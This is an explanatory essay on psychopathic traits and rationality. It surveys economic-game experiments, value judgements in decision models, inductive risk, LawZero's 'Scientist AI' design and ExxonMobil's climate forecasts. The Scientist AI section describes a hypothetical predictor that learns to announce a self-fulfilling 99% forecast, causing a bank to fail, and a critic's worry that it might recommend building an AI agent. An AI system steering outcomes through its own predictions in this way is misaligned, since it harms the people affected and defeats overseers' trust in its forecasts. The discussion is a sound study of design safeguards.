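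A more direct way to tell Howard from the petrol drinker is to supply the missing fact and see whether the person's choices change. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits*, did this with 267 people from 24 countries, although they didn't measure psychopathy. Participants played a computer game in which clicking on either of two planets earned 100 points half the time. Later, clicks on one planet attracted pirates, who stole so many points that clicking there usually lost more than it earned. After three rounds of this, the researchers told the players which planet attracted the pirates, checked that they had understood, and let them play once more.

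By then, 70 players had already learned to avoid the dangerous planet. Another 126 had not, but they avoided it almost completely once they knew. The remaining 71 kept clicking on it often, even after the explanation. Zeng and colleagues call the three groups Sensitive, Unaware and Compulsive. The Compulsive players disliked losing points as much as everyone else did, so indifference to the punishment doesn't explain their behaviour. Mindless habit doesn't explain it either, since they could say accurately how they had divided their clicks. Most of the 128 people who played again six months later fell into the same group as before.

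The Unaware players had the same problem as the petrol drinker. The Compulsive players were closer to Howard, but while he admits that he is choosing the lesser good, they thought their own mixture of clicks was the best way to win points. They also still blamed the safe planet for some of the attacks. They could repeat the fact in a test but had not fully built it into their beliefs and plans.

Nearly three-quarters of this general sample failed to avoid the dangerous planet until someone explained the danger, so a psychopathic offender's failure in a maze doesn't make him different in kind from other people. Researchers could test Maibom's claim properly by running the same game with people whom clinicians had rated on the PCL-R. If the explanation corrected their choices, as it did for the Unaware players, their problem would be a lack of information rather than a failure to use it.

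The game also bears on whether people learn from experience that harmful conduct leaves them worse off. Zeng and colleagues gave some players frequent small losses and others rare large ones, designed to total about the same. Players with frequent small losses were more likely to learn. Likewise, even if a cheat loses more than he gains by cheating, he may never learn this if people rarely catch him.

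### Games in prison

Games with real money can show how much someone cares about other people, which the maze and planet tasks can't. Balafoutas and colleagues tested 176 male inmates in two Greek prisons. Of these, 105 played a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the two farmers' harvest. The other 71 played only a game about bribery. Everyone played anonymously with other inmates, and the researchers credited the winnings from one randomly chosen game to each man's prison account.

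In the trust game, the first player could take €10 each or trust the second player with €40. The second player could then split the money equally or keep €35 and leave the first with €5. The researchers also gave prisoners ten choices between an equal and an unequal division to identify those who were spiteful. The table compares average scores on the Levenson scale, with the number of prisoners in brackets.

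| Behaviour | Average score of those who showed it | Average score of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 54.7 (47) | 62.4 (30) |
| Trusted the other player | 56.9 (16) | 57.6 (22) |
| Returned the other player's trust | 54.6 (26) | 64.8 (13) |
| Made spiteful choices | 64.8 (11) | 56.5 (66) |

High scorers were about as willing to trust as low scorers, but they were less likely to return trust or to cooperate. If they wanted money and cared little about the other man, they chose well. About 55% of the prisoners cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so the expected payoff was 6.3 for defecting and 4.3 for cooperating. A trusted player who kept €35 instead of sharing gained €15. These results fit the idea that high scorers give others less weight, and they show no sign of poor reasoning.

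Spite is different because it costs money. Suppose a prisoner prefers 4 for each player to 4.4 for himself and 5.2 for the other man. He also prefers 3.6 for himself and 2.8 for the other man to 4 each. Both times he gives up 0.4 to deprive the other man of 1.2, so his weight on the other man's payoff must be below −1/3. On the full set of ten choices, a fifth of the 105 prisoners counted as spiteful. In a simple comparison, these men scored higher than the rest on the impulsive scale (25.5 against 22.2), while the difference on the callous scale (37.9 against 34.4) could be due to chance. But when the researchers ran regressions, they found a link with both scales. What looks like a malicious preference may therefore partly be impulsiveness.

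The evidence has gaps. Complete psychopathy scores were available for only 77 of the 105 men in the prisoner's dilemma. In the bribery game, prisoners who accepted the highest bribe when playing officials also scored higher on psychopathy than the other officials, but only 23 men played that role. The other officials' reported average score of 25.75 can't be right because the lowest possible score is 26.

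Kuper-Smith and colleagues found no link between PCL-R scores and generosity among their 35 German inmates. Most of the men offered a stranger half of €100, and the correlation between psychopathy and the amount offered was only −0.17. In the prisoner's dilemma and three related games, which 24 of the men played, psychopathy barely correlated with cooperation. But the money was imaginary, the experimenter sat at the same table, and the prison provides therapy, so the men had reasons to look generous. A sample of 35 could also reliably detect only correlations of 0.4 or more. The German results therefore don't contradict the Greek ones, which could reflect a smaller effect.

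Scheeff and colleagues studied what makes violent offenders cooperate. They asked people to divide 10 units of money with a partner, whom they would meet for either one round or two. The offenders gave 4.3 units on average and the comparison group gave 5.1, but both responded in the same way to the prospect of another round. Across all participants, the average was 4.0 units in a single meeting, 5.4 in the first of two rounds and 3.6 in the last. The offenders understood as well as the comparison group that generosity can bring a return. Participants also gave more to members of their own group, even though the experimenters had created the groups for the study. Links between giving and psychopathy scores were not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

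### Forty rounds against the same partner

Balbuena and colleagues studied a longer interaction, in which each student played 40 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. From 448 male students who had completed the Levenson scale, they recruited 31 who scored in the top quarter and 29 who scored in the bottom quarter. Each player earned 2.5 points a round if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, he earned 5 points and his partner earned nothing. Two players could therefore earn as much by taking turns to exploit each other as by always cooperating.

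Balbuena and colleagues expected high scorers to defect more often, but they found no clear difference. High scorers defected without provocation 42% of the time and low scorers 45%. The groups differed more in how they responded to defection. High scorers retaliated 78% of the time and low scorers 68%. The researchers report that the difference in retaliation is highly significant, but their test appears to treat every round as independent, although each student made 40 connected choices.

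High scorers earned 73.48 points on average and low scorers 74.00, both much less than the 100 points that steady cooperation would have given them. After statistical adjustments, high scorers earned about half a point more per round than low scorers, but when two high scorers were paired, each earned about one point less. Since 18 of the 31 high scorers played one another, these gains and losses could largely cancel out in the totals.

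The half-point advantage is adjusted for the player's own choice in that round. Given that choice, his payoff depends only on what his partner did, so the estimate means that partners cooperated more often with high scorers. That would make sense if retaliation discouraged partners from defecting. It also fits another result. Players in mixed pairs had about half the odds of defecting of players in pairs of two low scorers or two high scorers, who defected about equally often.

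But there were only 13 mixed pairs, and the high scorers were about two years younger than the low scorers. The stakes were also very low, since each point was worth one cent and a typical player won about 74 cents on top of a guaranteed $5 and course credit. Some students may have been experimenting or playing to beat their partner, in which case their choices would be weak evidence of how they treat people when more is at stake.

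### The simulated population

Balbuena and colleagues then asked which way of playing would spread if success led to imitation or more offspring. They turned the students' average behaviour into two computer strategies, one for high scorers and one for low scorers, and added tit-for-tat. In the starting population, 90% of players used the low-scorer strategy and 5% used each of the others. The table shows each strategy's expected earnings over 40 rounds.

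| Strategy | Against low scorers | Against high scorers | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 80 | 74 | 82 |
| High scorers | 81 | 75 | 78 |
| Tit-for-tat | 78 | 74 | 100 |

The high-scorer strategy does slightly better than the low-scorer strategy against either kind of student, and worse against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat loses a little to both but earns 100 against itself. It drove out the other two in all 50 runs of the simulation, after about 11,000 generations on average.

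Balbuena and colleagues repeated the simulation with a less reliable version of tit-for-tat, which defects without provocation 15% of the time and fails to punish 15% of defections. This version earns only 86 against itself. This time the high-scorer strategy won all 50 runs, after about 57,000 generations on average. The researchers conclude that psychopathic behaviour can spread when people who normally cooperate sometimes fail to.

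The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, because the winning strategy was slightly less likely than the low-scorer strategy to defect without provocation. It differed mainly in retaliating more often, which a kind person could also do. It beat the low-scorer strategy by only about one point in 80, and that margin rests on the behaviour of 60 students.

Tit-for-tat's win depends on how often each strategy meets the others. The model appears to count each pairing equally, however rare one of the strategies is. If players met others in proportion to their numbers in the starting population, the payoffs in the table would give the high-scorer strategy an average of about 80.6, the low-scorer strategy 79.8 and tit-for-tat 78.9. Tit-for-tat's share of the population would then shrink at first. To grow from 5%, its users would need a way to find one another, much as Gauthier's constrained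 maximisers need to recognise each other.

### When the traits pay

In a single anonymous round, the game is designed so that a player gains by ignoring the other player's interests, and the Greek prisoners with high scores were more likely to do so. In a longer game, whether a player gains this way depends on how the partner responds. Balbuena and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 24 psychopathic male patients and 24 other men played against a computer, and the patients defected more often. The computer retaliated only after two defections in a row, so someone who defected every second round would never be punished. With the farmers' payoffs, he would average 8 a round, compared with 7 if he always cooperated.

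Other research that Balbuena and colleagues cite suggests that the fearless side of psychopathy is an advantage against forgiving opponents and a disadvantage against harsh ones. Psychopathic traits may also have mixed effects outside the laboratory. In one study of working life that they cite, career satisfaction was higher among fearless, dominant people and lower among self-centred, impulsive people. A single psychopathy score could hide both effects because it adds traits that help a person to traits that hold them back.

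Groups with more high scorers also tend to cooperate less, so someone who exploits trusting people does best when few others do the same. We can therefore learn little from his success about what would happen if everyone behaved as he does. This doesn't give him a reason to stop, since his behaviour may have little effect on how many others copy it.

### From earnings to rationality

We can't tell from these earnings who chose more rationally. A prisoner who shares €40 equally may care about the other man and give up €15 willingly, and one who keeps €35 may also get exactly what he wants. To judge their rationality, we would need to know each man's beliefs and preferences, and whether his choices were consistent with them.

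Because psychopathy scores combine several traits, it is also hard to tell which one is responsible when high scorers do badly. A man who loses money because he can't stop gambling may also be callous, but that doesn't mean callousness made him lose. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing people who are equally impulsive but differ in callousness, although this would take far more people than most of these studies had. They would also need more women, since the prison studies and the 40-round game included only men. The participants were mostly prisoners and students, whose behaviour may not be typical of callous people in general.

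Better studies could show whether callous people usually learn less from evidence than others, and whether a clear explanation corrects their mistakes. The answers would matter to anyone who has to deal with such people, but they would not settle whether sociopathic preferences can be rational. Even if every imprisoned psychopath reasoned badly, a patient and well-informed person might still give others no weight, as the landowner does. None of the participants came close to the fully rational agent Smith described, who has no false beliefs.

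Evidence of skilful reasoning wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose a callous woman avoided every shock, stopped the card game at the right moment and exploited only partners who would never retaliate. She would be instrumentally rational, and a good counterexample to the claim that callous people must be confused about how to get what they want. But Gewirth and Korsgaard could still say that she was wrong about what she had reason to want, and her results in these tasks couldn't show whether they were right.

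## Where value judgements enter a model used for decisions

The people who build a decision-support model have to put aims into it if it is to recommend anything, because predictions alone don't show which option is better. A person can choose without stating any aims, as the prisoner who keeps €35 does. One version of the landowner counted the forecast that a quarry would leave the neighbours 4 worse off against the quarry, and another counted it in the quarry's favour. Following an imaginary model from the first question to the recommendation shows where the facts are no longer enough to settle the choice.

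A regional government wants advice on whether to allow a weedkiller everywhere, ban it, or keep it away from a village. If it protects the village, growers will spray more near the border, and the run-off will reach people in the next country. The villagers, the growers and the people across the border are three groups of equal size, and we can assume for now that the model predicts their welfare perfectly, on a common scale.

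| Policy | Growers | Villagers | People over the border | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it everywhere | 14 | 5 | 3 | 22 |
| Keep it away from the village | 11 | 9 | 1 | 21 |
| Ban it | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |

### Whose outcomes count

Someone has to decide whose welfare gets a column in the table before any data is collected. If the government counts only its own residents, protecting the village scores 20, allowing the product 19 and banning it 13. If it also counts the people over the border, allowing the product comes first. A growers' association might commission a model with a single column, and allowing the product would come first there too.

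Each model could be right about everything it includes. The table has no column for fish or for people not yet born, and comparing it with the data would not reveal that as an error. Even people who want to keep values out of science can accept this. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, explains that the ideal of value-free science lets moral and political values influence the choice of topic and forbids them only in judging what the evidence supports.

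### Adding up welfare

A social welfare function is a rule that combines individuals' welfare into one ranking of outcomes. The rule we have used so far, simple addition, favours allowing the weedkiller everywhere. A rule that counts only the worst-off group's welfare favours the ban, which leaves nobody below 6. Adding the square roots of the figures, which gives more weight to gains for people who have little, also favours the ban, but only narrowly, by 7.74 to 7.71.

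In 1955 Harsanyi gave an argument for adding. His aggregation theorem is about prospects, meaning options whose outcomes may be uncertain. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state it with three assumptions:

- Each person's evaluation of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The moral evaluation of prospects satisfies them too.
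- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better. (This is called ex-ante Pareto.)

The moral ranking must therefore order prospects by a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with a two-person example. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has a utility of 1 for each of them and a coconut 0. An apple has a utility of *a* for Ann, and a strawberry has a utility of *s* for Bob. Giving each of them a banana has a moral score of 1, and giving each a coconut has a moral score of 0. We want to find the moral score, *x*, of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

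1. Toss a coin. On heads both get the fruit just mentioned, and on tails both get coconuts. Compare this with a toss that gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry on tails. Each person has the same chances in both lotteries, so by ex-ante Pareto the lotteries are equally good.
2. Ann finds an apple exactly as good as a chance *a* of a banana and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut in any case, the moral ranking must agree with her. So if a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has a moral score of *w*, an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob scores *a* × *w*.
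3. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob scores *s* × *v*, where *v* is the score of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob.
4. The first lottery is worth half of *x*, and the second is worth half of *aw* plus half of *sv*. They are equally good, so *x* = *aw* + *sv*.

The theorem is impressive because none of its assumptions involves addition, but it does not determine the weights. If *a* is 0.6, *s* is 0.5 and only one of the two can have something better than a coconut, equal weights of 0.5 favour Ann by 0.30 to 0.25, while weights of 0.4 for Ann and 0.6 for Bob favour Bob by 0.30 to 0.24.

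The theorem also doesn't show that a consistent person must care about others. The landowner who gives her neighbours no weight satisfies the four axioms but violates ex-ante Pareto. If two tenants offered her the same benefit and one of them would poison the neighbours' well, she would be indifferent between them. Concern for others is therefore an assumption, and even a tiny positive weight satisfies it. At a weight of 0.01 on her neighbours' welfare, she would still lease to the quarry.

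Some critics reject the axioms. The economist Peter Diamond, for example, rejected Independence for moral evaluation. If a hospital has one dose of a drug for two equally ill patients, and it is equally good for either to have it, the axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to the first patient. Diamond thought the toss could be better because it gives both patients a fair chance. A defender can reply that fairness is part of the outcome, so receiving the drug after a fair toss differs from receiving it through favouritism. This preserves Independence, but the modeller then has to decide how much fairness is worth.

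### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices between lotteries and may not measure welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that the philosopher John Broome calls the missing connection between these utilities and well-being "the standard objection".

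In the example of the rice and grape growers who insured each other, each grower's utility was the square root of their final harvest. Perhaps the second 50 units benefit a grower less than the first 50, or perhaps every unit is equally good for them and they just dislike risk. In the second case, sharing 100 units equally raises the sum of their utilities from 10 to about 14.14 without raising their total welfare. We can't tell which description is right from their choices between lotteries alone.

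Putting different people's figures on one scale is a further problem. If we halve all the growers' figures in the weedkiller table, their ranking of the policies and their attitude to every lottery stay the same. But the totals become 15 for allowing the product, 15.5 for protecting the village and 17 for banning it, so the recommendation reverses. Many models set a common scale by converting everything into money. That scale isn't neutral, because a rich grower may offer more to keep spraying than a poor villager can offer to stop him, even if the villager has much more at stake.

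### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A modeller might try to avoid these comparisons by using only each group's ranking of the policies. Suppose the growers rank them allow, protect the village, ban; the villagers rank them protect, ban, allow; and the people over the border rank them ban, allow, protect. Two of the three groups then prefer allowing the product to protecting the village, two prefer protecting the village to the ban, and two prefer the ban to allowing the product. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each group's ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

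Another method gives each option two points for every first place and one for every second. Here all three policies get three points, so this method doesn't produce a winner either.

In the middle of the twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, no method of turning the rankings of two or more people over three or more options into a collective ranking can meet five plausible conditions. In outline, they are:

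- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem shows that, under its conditions, people's rankings alone contain too little information to construct a coherent idea of the common good. It is sometimes taken to show that no such idea is possible. But the theorem doesn't exclude adding up welfare on a common scale, which gives a complete and transitive ranking, because this method uses more information than people's rankings. Arrow held that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". Sen replied that someone evaluating social policies may be justified in making such comparisons,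 and may even need to.

Sen has the better case for this purpose. Most people are confident that a broken leg is worse for one person than a missed bus is for another, and a model that ignored this would produce bad recommendations. But a modeller who uses finer comparisons should say where they came from, because halving one group's scale can reverse the result.

### How much the future counts

The next choice concerns time. Most economic models discount future costs and benefits, which means that they shrink them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a rate of *r*, damage of *D* in *t* years has a present value of *D*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. For damage of 1,000,000 in 100 years:

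| Discount rate | Calculation | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000/1.01^100 | about 370,000 |
| 5% | 1,000,000/1.05^100 | about 7,600 |

If a filter that costs 50,000 today would prevent all this damage, its benefit in the model exceeds its cost at a discount rate of 1% but not at 5%. The two are equal at about 3%. Two modellers could therefore agree about every chemical reaction and every future illness and still give opposite advice because they chose different discount rates.

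Some reasons for discounting are largely factual. Extra money may do less for richer people. If the same amount matters half as much to someone twice as rich, and incomes grow by 1% a year, a modeller gets the 370,000 figure while counting everyone's welfare equally. To justify the 5% figure in the same way, incomes would have to grow by 5% a year for a century, leaving people about 131 times as rich.

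Another reason is that money can earn a return. If 7,600 invested today at 5% would grow to about 1,000,000, it seems wasteful to spend 50,000 on the filter. This argument is strong if someone invests the money and the people who suffer the damage receive it. Otherwise, those people don't benefit from the fact that somebody could have compensated them.

Discounting welfare itself is different. At 5% a year, one death today counts for as much as about 131 deaths 100 years from now. Sidgwick's principles of prudence and impartial benevolence both count against this. The fact that a pain will happen in a hundred years also seems much like the fact that it will happen on a Tuesday as a reason for caring less about it. Someone can deny this, but they would be taking a moral view, not reporting a finding about the future.

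### How much evidence is enough

So far we have assumed perfect predictions. In practice the evidence is incomplete, and somebody has to decide when it is strong enough to act on. Suppose the same government has to decide whether to ban a solvent that may cause cancer. A needless ban would cause a loss of 1, and failing to ban a harmful solvent would cause a loss of 9. If *p* is the probability that the solvent is harmful, a ban has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and no ban has an expected loss of 9*p*. The ban is better when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 0.1.

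The firm that makes the solvent would bear the whole cost of withdrawing it needlessly, but only 1 of the 9 if it turned out to be harmful. If the firm counts only its own losses, it will wait until *p* is above 0.5. When the model gives a probability of 0.3, the two calculations are:

| | Expected cost of removing the solvent | Expected cost of keeping it on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7 | 2.7 |
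| The firm | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The government and the firm have the same evidence, but by their own standards the government should ban the solvent and the firm should keep selling it. The firm is like the factory owner with his tank of waste, since other people bear most of the damage.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements within science itself, because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

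Inductive risk is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) showed that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion. Its main example has three stages and comes from research on dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants.

Researchers must choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals must be to count as an effect. A stricter standard leads to fewer false alarms but more missed harms. In regulation, false alarms tend to burden industry and missed harms tend to damage public health. Only a better study, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors, and in the 1990s a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

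They then have to classify what they see. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the paper industry's request in 1990. The three evaluations gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree, so they settled the classifications by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after that evaluation. Hiding the doses normally keeps pathologists from favouring one result, but here they could recognise the slides from higher doses by the visible liver damage, and most of the doubtful growths were on those slides.

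Finally, researchers have to interpret the results. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours. This could mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold, as toxicologists assume for most poisons. But there were only 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one rat in a hundred, there would be about a 60% chance that it affected none of the 50. Someone who compares dioxin to radiation, which scientists assume carries some risk at any dose, will extend the curve down to zero and conclude that no dose is safe.

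Douglas claims that when the evidence leaves a choice open and the consequences of a mistake are foreseeable, scientists ought to take those consequences into account. She doesn't think they may believe whatever suits their values, since wishing that dioxin were safe is no evidence that it is.

### Leaving the costs to someone else

The modeller can keep their own values out of the decision about the solvent by reporting a probability of 0.3 and letting the government and the firm weigh the consequences for themselves. Jeffrey (1956) defended this division of labour in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. In his example, a physician wants to inoculate a child, and a veterinarian a monkey, from a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A scientist who simply declares the vaccine safe or unsafe can't suit both of them, but one who gives them the probability that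 it contains live virus lets each decide according to what is at stake.

Rudner had anticipated this, and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He seems right, because someone who offers odds on a horse expresses a degree of confidence without first accepting a theory about how confident to be. But Jeffrey admitted that his view faced great practical difficulties and that textbooks list the laws of electrodynamics without attaching probabilities.

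Douglas's examples are a better reply. The 0.3 may result from a decision to treat doubtful growths as malignant. If treating them as benign would have given 0.08, the government's choice depends on that decision. But the government sees only the final number, so it can't correct for a judgement it doesn't know anyone has made.

The modeller could disclose the judgement by hedging, saying that the probability is 0.3 if the doubtful growths are malignant and 0.08 if they are not. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* supports hedging when an unhedged claim would depend on standards that are not widely shared. The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended value-free science by pointing to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which states its uncertainties explicitly. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to translate its findings for the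 people who will use them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that science advisers can't avoid value judgements, for deep-seated practical reasons.

Hedging is hard to carry through because the possible combinations multiply. Three readings of the slides and two views about thresholds already give six probabilities. A few more choices would give hundreds, and a minister who wants a page of advice can't use them all. Whoever picks which to include decides which mistakes are more likely.

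So the defenders of value-free science are right about the last step but too optimistic about the earlier ones. A modeller who reports a probability instead of a verdict leaves the user free to weigh the consequences differently, and can test whether the recommendation holds under other reasonable assumptions. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science‑Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and draw up several packages of policies for different goals. For the weedkiller, advisers would present the best policy for residents, the best for everyone's total welfare and the best for the worst-off group.

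But separating the facts from the value judgements doesn't ensure that anyone uses good values. The firm can have an accurate estimate of 0.3 and still go on selling the solvent.

### A predictor without preferences

Researchers at LawZero, an organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, are trying to build an AI system that separates prediction from preference by design. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that a system is an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, goals and affordances (actions open to it). Their planned system would have a great deal of intelligence, few affordances and, as far as possible, no goals. One part, the generator, would propose hypotheses and explanations. The other, the estimator, would give probabilities, and the generator could act only with the estimator's approval.

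The training data need care because people write to persuade and entertain as well as to inform. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore attribute each claim to its source. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth, even though his claim is false. A system trained on attributed statements can learn what people say without learning to repeat it as fact.

By their definition, even a small adjustment in training can introduce a preference, as when a classifier's designers artificially give one class double weight. In the solvent example, if the designers gave harmful cases nine times the weight of harmless ones, a model that would otherwise give 0.3 would be trained towards (9 × 0.3)/(9 × 0.3 + 0.7), or about 0.79. The firm would then withdraw the solvent, believing 0.79 to be a fact about chemistry when it was partly a judgement about how bad cancer is. Withdrawing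 it might be a good result, but the designers would have brought it about by misinforming the firm.

The main safeguard is consequence invariance, which means that the estimator's training must not depend on how good or bad the effects of its predictions are under any utility function. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for their results.

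Predictions that change what they predict are the difficult case. Imagine a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the system announces 5%, and a 99% chance if it announces 99%, because depositors will panic. Both announcements would be accurate, but the outcome is easier to predict after the second, with an average squared error of about 0.01 instead of about 0.05. A system trained to reduce its errors after the event could therefore learn to announce 99% and so cause the bank to fail, even though nobody gave it a goal concerning banks.

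Fornasiere and colleagues propose to ask only hypothetical questions in training, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system announced a given number. If several announcements would prove accurate, a rule that ignores their effects can choose between them, for example by picking the least committal one about the future. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the system answers these hypothetical questions accurately. They describe the work as still under way, so consequence invariance is so far a design requirement, not a demonstrated property of a finished system.

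*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online post, doubts that removing goals would make such a system safe. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting on the world, since two things that occur together may have a common cause. A commenter answered that the system could use what people have already written about causes. It could presumably also learn from reports of experiments. It would still know less than a scientist who can run new ones, which would make it less useful but wouldn't mean it had hidden goals. The cancer example is harder to answer, because a plan can be dangerous even if the system that wrote it doesn't want anyone to carry it out.

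Fornasiere and colleagues accept that their system "could still be misused" and say access will need restrictions. They suggest letting users ask only for facts, not for what some expert would do in their place. Another copy of the system would estimate each answer's chance of leading to significant harm and block the dangerous ones. But somebody still has to decide which effects count as harm and how much risk is too much, just as the government had to decide when to ban the solvent.

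A filter also has trouble with questions that good and bad people have equal reason to ask. A physician and a poisoner both want to know whether a dose is lethal, and they can ask in the same words. Without information about the person asking, the filter must allow both questions or block both. Allowing them helps the poisoner kill, while blocking them denies the physician a test that could save her patient.

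Users can supply their own aims, so the predictor doesn't need to share them. The landowner could ask how each lease would affect her own welfare and her neighbours', and then decide how much weight to give each effect. The kind and malicious versions of her would get the same answers to the same questions from the same neutral system, but would sign different leases.

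## What people with a stake do with accurate information and models

The firm that kept selling its solvent and the estimate it ignored were imaginary, but real companies also commission forecasts of the harm their products may do. We can sometimes compare their scientists' predictions with their leaders' public statements. One of the best-documented cases is the oil company Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.

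### ExxonMobil's climate projections

In 2015 journalists uncovered memos in which Exxon's scientists had warned managers about global warming since the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, examined how accurate the scientists' forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company researchers, and found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, mostly with academic co-authors, and the other four were taken from outside work.

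Supran and colleagues tested whether the warming per decade in each projection agreed with the warming observed afterwards, up to 2019, given the uncertainty in both. Ten of the 16 projections agreed with the observations, two were too high, and four were too low.

A model can get the physics right and still fail this test because people emitted more or less carbon dioxide than its builders expected. The researchers therefore also compared the warming for a given increase in the heat that greenhouse gases trap, and 12 of the 16 passed. Some projections came from the same graph and differed only in their emissions assumptions. If we count each graph or table once, 10 of 12 passed on warming per decade and 9 of 12 after the adjustment for emissions. The study's headline range of 63% to 83% comes from these ways of counting.

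A vague projection passes such tests easily because its margin of error is wide. The study therefore also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with that of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. The 16 projections averaged 67%, which means their errors were typically about a third of the no-warming forecast's. The company's scientists therefore forecast warming about as well as academic and government scientists, whose 18 projections averaged 69%.

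In public, the company's leaders described the science very differently. A 1988 internal memo had recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in conclusions about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough to tell how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. A confidential Exxon briefing from 1982 had projected a difference of about 1.3°C. That projection had a skill score of 82%, although it narrowly failed the test on warming per decade.

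Borenstein and Bussewitz (2023), in *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*, report that company spokesman Todd Spitler responded that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are wrong, and that critics had recast well-intended internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. According to Scientific American, the company also said its scientists had only kept pace with the field and it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers available to the public.

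Anyone could read the papers, which is a good answer to the charge that the company hid its research. But it doesn't explain why two chief executives dismissed climate models when their own scientists' models agreed with everyone else's. Supran and Oreskes aren't disinterested, because both have given expert help in lawsuits against the industry and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in it. But their scoring method follows an earlier study of academic models, and other researchers can repeat it.

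The documents show what the scientists told managers, but not what the managers believed. Some may have accepted the projections and put profit first, as the solvent firm did. Others may have persuaded themselves that the models were poor, which would be an epistemic fault. We also don't know what the company would have said if its models had been worse, so the case is no evidence that good forecasting made its conduct worse. It does show that an organisation's leaders can publicly cast doubt on its own accurate forecasts of serious harm to others.

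### Choosing not to know

Exxon's managers received the forecasts from their own staff. When people can avoid learning how their choices affect others, they often do. Kuang, Dana and Weber demonstrated this with a simple game in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). One player chooses A or B, and the choice determines how many dollars each player earns.

| Choice | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
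|---|---|---|
| A | 6 for the chooser, 1 for the partner | 6 for the chooser, 5 for the partner |
| B | 5 for the chooser, 5 for the partner | 5 for the chooser, 1 for the partner |

Of the choosers who knew that their interests conflicted with their partner's, 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that the partner would get $4 more. Other choosers knew only that a coin toss had decided whether their interests conflicted, and they could click a button to find out for free. In this group, 44% didn't click. When interests did conflict, only 37% of the group chose B.

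Some people in the original experiment may have stayed ignorant only to avoid the effort of clicking or to finish sooner. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on that experiment, Larson and Capra (2009) replaced the button with two folders that took equal effort to open, only one of which revealed the partner's payoffs. The researchers also couldn't tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. When interests conflicted, 22% chose B, compared with 78% of those who had full information from the start. Only 27 people made choices, so these percentages are rough, but they are consistent with the original results.

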